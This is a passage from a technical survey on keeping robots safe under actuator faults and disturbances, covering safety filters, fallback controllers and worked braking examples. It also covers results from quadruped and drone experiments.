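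When a fault only weakens an actuator, engineers need to compute the safe region only for the worst severity in the test envelope. For example, brakes at three quarters of their strength can do everything that brakes at half strength can, so a state that is safe with the weaker brakes is also safe with the stronger ones. A locked joint and a free-swinging joint need separate safe regions, because neither can do everything that the other can.

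A rogue motor is the worst case for several faults, because its possible outputs include zero, any constant value and everything a weak motor could produce. If the healthy motors can keep the robot safe whatever the rogue one does, they can also do so when it is dead, weak or stuck at one output. However, this test can be too cautious. With two thrusters on a line, the calculation shows no spare force after a rogue failure, although the craft could manage with one thruster dead. The test also misses jammed joints, because a jammed gear can resist more force than the motor could produce.

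A robot that has to survive any single fault must stay where the safe regions for all the single faults overlap, and it must be able to remain there while it has no fault. Engineers can check this by treating everything outside the overlap as the failure set and computing a further safe region, as Lin and colleagues did for the rover's lights. If no such region exists, the robot can't do its job and also be ready for every fault on the list. Engineers must then add actuators, slow the robot down or accept that it won't survive some faults.

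Estimating how likely each fault is can help shorten the list of faults. If each of twelve joints fails independently in one run out of 1,000, about one run in 80 has a single failure and about one in 15,000 has two. But motors often share a cable, a battery or a cooling system, and then several fail together far more often than they would independently. The failure of a shared cable therefore belongs on the list as one fault that disables several motors. *FT-WBC* similarly weakened all three motors of a leg at once in training.

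## Safety filters and fallback controllers at run time

A safety filter keeps a robot inside its computed safe region while the robot runs. It checks each command from the learned controller before the command reaches the motors, and replaces any that could take the robot out of the region. Engineers also call this run-time assurance. The learned controller does not need to be verified, because the safety argument depends on the filter, the model behind it and the fallback controller that takes over when the filter rejects a command.

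### Checking one command

At every control step the filter does the following:

1. Take the robot's state $x$ and the command $u_{\text{task}}$ that the learned controller proposes.
2. Find the worst next state that an allowed disturbance could produce.
3. If that state is in the safe region, pass the command to the motors.
4. Otherwise, intervene.

With the value function $V$ from the Isaacs equation, the filter passes the command if

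$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x, u_{\text{task}}, d)\big) \ge 0.$$

The filter only needs to look one step ahead because $V$ already accounts for everything that could happen later. If the robot starts in the safe region, an exact filter can always find a command that keeps it there.

### Switching to a fallback or changing the command slightly

A switching filter lets the learned controller run until the last moment at which safety is still certain. It then hands control to a fallback controller, which gives the command with the highest worst-case value.

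The alternative is to make the smallest change to the command that keeps the robot safe. Filters of this kind use a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or more only in states where the robot can stay safe. At each step the filter solves

$$\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{d} h\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge \beta\big(h(x)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. If $\beta(h) = h/2$, the robot may use at most half of its remaining margin in one step. The filter uses $h$ to determine which commands are permitted, whereas a barrier certificate for a fixed controller shows that a particular network is safe. Oh and colleagues proved that the exact value function $V$ can serve as $h$, which lets the filter use the whole safe region instead of a conservative subset.

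Suppose the braking robot is 1 metre from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and its learned controller does not brake. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a push of up to 1 m/s², the lowest possible value at the next step is 6 centimetres. The switching filter passes the command because this is above zero, but one step later it has to apply full braking at 4 m/s². A smallest-change filter with $\beta(h) = h/2$ instead brakes at about 1.5 m/s² straight away.

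With an exact value function both filters keep the robot safe, and the switching filter interferes less often.

### When to take over and when to hand back

A filter that switches to a fallback controller also needs a rule for switching back, or the robot will finish its job under a slow fallback. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for switching in both directions. Its decision software runs every $\Delta$ seconds and uses two sets of states, a safe set and a smaller "safer" set inside it.

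- While the learned controller is in charge, the software switches to the safe controller unless the robot is certain to stay in the safe set for the next $2\Delta$ seconds, whatever commands the learned controller gives.
- While the safe controller is in charge, the software hands control back once the robot is in the safer set.

The look-ahead covers two intervals because one may pass before the next check and another before the safe controller runs. The safe controller must be able to keep the robot in the safe set forever, and must eventually bring it into the safer set and hold it there for at least $\Delta$. No sequence of commands may take the robot from the safer set to outside the safe set within $2\Delta$, which prevents control from switching straight back to the safe controller. Engineers can check these conditions without examining the learned controller if they know the range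 of commands it can give and how often it runs.

Allowing for every possible command makes the filter cautious. Suppose the braking robot's controller could also make it accelerate towards the wall at 4 m/s². At 2 m/s, a filter that checks every 0.1 seconds has to take over when the robot is 2.0 metres from the wall, although a robot that brakes at once needs only 0.67 metres to stop. Checking every 0.01 seconds reduces the takeover distance to 0.78 metres.

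Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a drone that patrols a city with known, stationary obstacles and no wind. On one test route, the drone took 14 seconds with the switching rule, compared with 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 10 seconds with the fast controller alone, which could cause a collision. They then simulated 104 hours of flight, in which the fast controllers were active more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

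In every crash, the decision software had switched to the safe controller, but the computer ran that controller too late. The proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which does guarantee this, would prevent these crashes. They also flew the system on a real drone but do not report how many flights they made.

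A filter can also act too late even when its software runs on time. If it intervenes only at the boundary of the safe region, the robot may cross that boundary between two checks. Engineers often add a hand-tuned margin to prevent this. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) calculates the margin instead. The calculation starts from the finished value function and runs for one control interval, assuming the most harmful command and disturbance. The filter takes over in any state from which the robot could leave the safe region within that interval.

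In one simulated example, a small car that updated its commands every 0.2 seconds cut into an obstacle when using the ordinary boundary but avoided it when using the expanded one. A margin of one interval is enough only if the fallback command takes effect immediately, so SOTER includes a second interval to allow for a delay.

### A filter that needs only a simulator

The filters above predict the next state with the equations of motion, $f$. The robust Q-function filter, which Oh and colleagues presented in April 2026, needs no equations while the robot runs. It uses a network trained to estimate

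$$Q(x,u,d) = \min\big\{g(x),\; V(f(x,u,d))\big\},$$

which is the worst margin, now or later, if the controller gives command $u$, the disturbance is $d$, and both sides play perfectly afterwards. As with their pendulum, training needs only a simulator, in which a controller network and an adversary network play against each other.

At run time, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

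$$Q\big(x, u, \tilde d(x,u)\big) \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big),$$

where $\tilde d(x,u)$ is the adversary network's reply to command $u$. The original adversary has learned to exploit only the fallback controller, and the filter may consider commands that the fallback would never give. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adversary further against controllers saved from several training runs.

The Q-function filter was tested on a simulated 36-dimensional quadruped, a Unitree Go2. The adversary could push any point on the robot's body with up to 50 newtons in any direction. A trial counted as a failure if any corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the Q-function filter.

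Fifty trials without a failure put the failure rate against this adversary below 5.8% at 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to other adversaries. The filter predicts disturbances with the same network that served as the adversary, so its predictions matched the adversary's behavior exactly. A harder test would be to train a new adversary against the filtered robot, as the ETH Zurich researchers did after repairing ANYmal's controller. None of the trials used hardware.

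### Why the switching filter did so badly

With exact values, a switching filter would have kept the robot safe starting from any state in the safe region. Oh and colleagues attribute the learned version's low safe rate to errors in the learned value, which are amplified when the filter intervenes at the last minute. They also report that the filter switched rapidly between the two controllers, so the robot made little progress.

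If the braking robot's learned value is 10 centimetres too high, a switching filter starts braking 0.57 metres from the wall instead of 0.67, and under the full push the robot hits the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. The same error 3 metres from the wall would have done no harm. But a switching filter lets the robot travel to the boundary of the safe region, where a small error makes a correct decision wrong. The fallback is also a trained network, and it has to take over in the states where it has the least room for mistakes.

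The rapid switching probably occurred because the filter returned control to the same walking controller once the fallback had raised the value slightly above zero, and that controller led the robot back to the boundary. The filter had no separate condition for returning control, such as SOTER's safer set. The switching may also have caused some of the failures, because it kept returning the robot to the states where value errors matter most.

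Changing the command gradually does not remove the error. Suppose that the learned value starts at 1 metre and is always 10 centimetres too high, and that the filter lets it fall by at most a tenth of its current value at each step. If the learned controller keeps steering towards danger, the learned value can reach 10 centimetres after 22 steps, when the true value is zero. The filter only delays this outcome, though the delay may be enough for a walking robot to recover from a push.

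The experiment does not show how much the rapid switching contributed to the failures, if at all. A switching filter that took over earlier, or handed control back later, might have done much better than 38%.

### Staying safe without getting stuck

A filter can also keep a robot safe by preventing it from completing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) extended the Q-function filter to a Go2 that has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. If the filter's only objective is to avoid falls, it gives no weight to crossing the gap and can block the jump. Adding the far side as a goal may lead the robot to cross in a way that makes it fall on landing.

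The value function is trained in two stages. The first stage finds the states on the far side where the robot can safely remain forever. The second finds the states from which the robot can safely reach one of those states. The filter then rejects commands that would make a safe crossing impossible.

The table gives percentages from 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, with pushes of up to 30 newtons from a learned adversary.

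| What the filter preserves | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 85.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Safety until the far side | 63.4 | 87.4 | 63.3 |
| Safety, crossing and safety afterwards | 86.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 |

The safety-only filter did almost as well as the new one on safety, so reporting only the safety results would have hidden the difference between them. The underlying controller could only walk towards the far side. The filter's changes produced the crouch and the jump, so the "smallest safe change" to a command can be large.

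The theory guarantees that a safe crossing remains possible, but not that the robot will complete it. The theory also assumes exact values, and with learned values the robot still failed in 13% of episodes. The paper shows a real Go2 jumping the gap and landing safely, but does not give the number of attempts.

### Allowing for errors in the learned value

One remedy for an unreliable value is to intervene while it is still well above zero. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, do this in a filter that keeps a Unitree Go1 quadruped from hitting obstacles. The filter represents the robot only by its position and heading. A network trained on grid calculations for 1,000 random obstacle layouts estimates $V$ from a laser scan and a bound on the disturbance. When the estimate falls to a threshold $\delta$, the filter makes the smallest change to the commanded speed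 and turning rate that should stop the value from falling further.

Lin and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.49 metres after comparing the network's output with exact grid values at ten million points from layouts it had not trained on. Using conformal prediction, they found that the network overestimates the value by more than 0.22 metres in at most 10% of cases, by more than 0.49 metres in at most 1%, and by more than 0.99 metres in at most 0.1%.

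They then ran 100 simulated trials of each combination below, with unusual payloads and floor friction. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

| Controller | No filter | Filter without the threshold $\delta$ | Filter without disturbance estimate | Complete filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network trained to run and avoid obstacles | 25 | 19 | 35 | 9 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles, learned walking policy | 28 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
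| Planner that ignores obstacles, learned walking policy | 80 | 55 | 79 | 8 |

The threshold helped every controller, most of all the one that ignored obstacles, but it also slowed the robot. With the single network, the robot's average speed in successful runs fell from 1.70 to 1.22 m/s when Lin and colleagues added the threshold.

In narrow corridors, a threshold of half a metre leaves the robot almost nowhere to walk. Lin and colleagues removed the threshold for demonstrations in cluttered rooms, and also ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The robot therefore lacked this protection against value errors where the obstacles were closest. Lin and colleagues warn that the error rates come from simulated layouts and may not hold in the real world.

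Oh et al. suggest simulating the next few seconds before passing a command, with the fallback controller in charge and the adversary applying disturbances. If the simulated robot fails, the filter rejects the command, even if the learned value indicates that it is safe. This check needs a simulator that runs faster than real time, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the strength of the adversary.

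### Disturbances above the assumed bound

A safe region guarantees safety only for disturbances within its assumed bound, so the filter for the Go1 updates the bound as it runs. It predicts the robot's position from recent commands, compares this with the measured position, and treats the difference as a disturbance. It then discards the most extreme fifth of its recent estimates and sets the bound to the average of the rest plus two standard deviations. In simulation, the filter without these updates helped two of the controllers only slightly and made the third collide more often than with no filter.

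Lin and colleagues also tested five controllers on the real robot, with ten trials per controller on a normal floor and ten on a course with an oil-soaked tarpaulin before the first obstacle. On the normal floor, the filter reduced collisions from 31 in 50 trials to one. With the tarpaulin, it reduced them from 48 to nine. All five controllers used the same filter, which was not retrained for any of them. Like the reachability planner for the same type of robot, it protects only against collisions, not falls.

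A failure rate of nine in 50 is still high. One likely cause is that the filter compares positions two seconds apart, so a sudden slip takes about two seconds to fully affect the estimate. At 2 m/s, the robot covers 4 metres in that time. Lin and colleagues list this delay among the reasons for the remaining collisions.

A fixed bound also handles short, strong pushes badly. If the bound is high enough to cover them, the calculation assumes that a push of that strength could last for ever. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the total effort of the disturbance instead of its peak. For a given fallback controller, they define

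$$J(x) = \inf_{d} \int_0^T \ell(d_t)\, dt,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the effort of a disturbance per second, for example its strength $|d|$, and $T$ is the moment when the robot enters the failure set. $J$ is the least total effort that can make the robot fail from state $x$. The simplest version of the filter passes commands while $J(x)$ is above a chosen budget $D$ and switches to the fallback when it is not. So and colleagues prove that a robot that starts with $J(x) \ge D$ stays safe as long as the total effort remains below $D$.

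Suppose the braking robot is 0.8 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, and its fallback brakes at 4 m/s². A push has to add at least 0.53 m/s to its speed to make it hit the wall. A push of 5 m/s² that lasts a tenth of a second adds 0.5 m/s, and the robot stops 4 centimetres short. If the only assumption were that pushes never exceed 5 m/s², no distance would count as safe, because a push stronger than the braking could last indefinitely.

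A steady wind eventually uses up any budget. This matters less for the switching version, because in its proof only the effort during a single takeover can cause a failure.

In a hardware test by So and colleagues, a Go2 walked through four waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random moments. LEAP had the highest safety rate, followed by a filter with a fixed disturbance bound. They plot the rates but do not give the figures or the number of trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An external system tracked both robots, and a central computer sent their commands. The value of $J$ also came from reinforcement learning, and the proof does not cover errors in that value.

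### A fallback that does not fit the robot

A filter that intervenes in time still needs a fallback that works. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested a robot whose mass differs from the assumed value. Their policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. The filter uses a simplified model to predict a critical quantity, such as the tilt, at the end of that period. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a classical feedback controller takes over and updates its command at the shortest interval.

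In simulation, the filter and fallback stayed tuned for the normal mass while the actual mass was changed by up to 30% either way. With 30% less mass, a classical method that uses the model to choose its update times failed on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole. The filtered policy stayed stable on both. On the cart, the filter overrode 13.91% of commands, and the average time between updates fell by 37% to 0.20 seconds. Training with masses varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity to mass, with almost no loss of performance at the normal mass.

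In simulations of a drone with 12 state variables, the filter never had to intervene at any of the tested masses, so these tests do not show that it works. The fallback would have made matters worse. Haroon and colleagues report that when it holds each command for the shortest interval, 0.04 seconds, deviations in the linear model can grow by 19% per update. At that rate, they would be almost six times as large after ten updates, or 0.4 seconds. The researchers kept this flaw deliberately, to test the policy where their proof does not apply. They say a shorter interval or a redesigned fallback could restore the proof near the hovering state. None of these tests used hardware.

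A damaged actuator can make the fallback ineffective. If the brakes of the robot in front of the wall lose half their strength, a filter designed for healthy brakes still doesn't intervene until the robot is 0.67 metres from the wall. The fallback then commands full braking but gets only half, and under the full push the robot hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. A smallest-change filter has the same problem, because the robot can no longer carry out some of the commands the filter treats as safe.

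The remedy is to store a fallback with each post-fault safe region and load the matching pair once the robot detects the fault. This works only if the robot is still inside the new region. Where possible, engineers should choose a fallback that needs few working parts. For example, an arm with spring-loaded brakes can stop without any motor. SOTER similarly reserves battery charge for landing by ordering the robot to land if worst-case power use over the next $2\Delta$ seconds could leave too little. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

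The Go1's disturbance estimate can partly compensate for an actuator fault without diagnosing it. If a weak leg makes the robot walk more slowly than commanded, the filter treats the difference as a larger disturbance and keeps the robot farther from obstacles, but it cannot prevent a fall. None of the filter experiments above included a disabled actuator.

### A sensor that misleads the controller and the filter

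A filter usually reads the same sensors as the controller it supervises, so one false reading can cause errors in both. If the braking robot's sensor reads 0.3 metres too long, the filter takes over at a reading of 0.67 metres, when the true distance is 0.37 metres. Under the full push, the robot then hits the wall at 1.3 m/s, although every reading until then was consistent with safety. Desai and colleagues state that their guarantee requires trusted software that estimates the drone's state accurately within known bounds.

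If such a bound $\bar e$ exists, the filter can require a command to be safe for every state that fits the reading $\hat x$:

$$\min_{|e| \le \bar e}\; \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(\hat x + e, u, d)\big) \ge 0.$$

For the braking robot, this gives the 0.97-metre reading in the earlier table of faults. In other situations, there may be no command that is safe in every possible case. For example, if a robot is certainly near a wall but the wall could be on either side, there may be a safe command for each case but none that is safe for both.

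For errors without a known bound, engineers can give the filter its own sensor, preferably of a different type, so that a single fault does not affect both the filter and the controller. The filter can also compare the measured movement with the commanded one. If the Go1's position reading froze while the robot was walking at 1 m/s, the filter would estimate a disturbance of up to 1 m/s and become more conservative. This comparison would not detect a constant position error, because the measured movement would still be correct.
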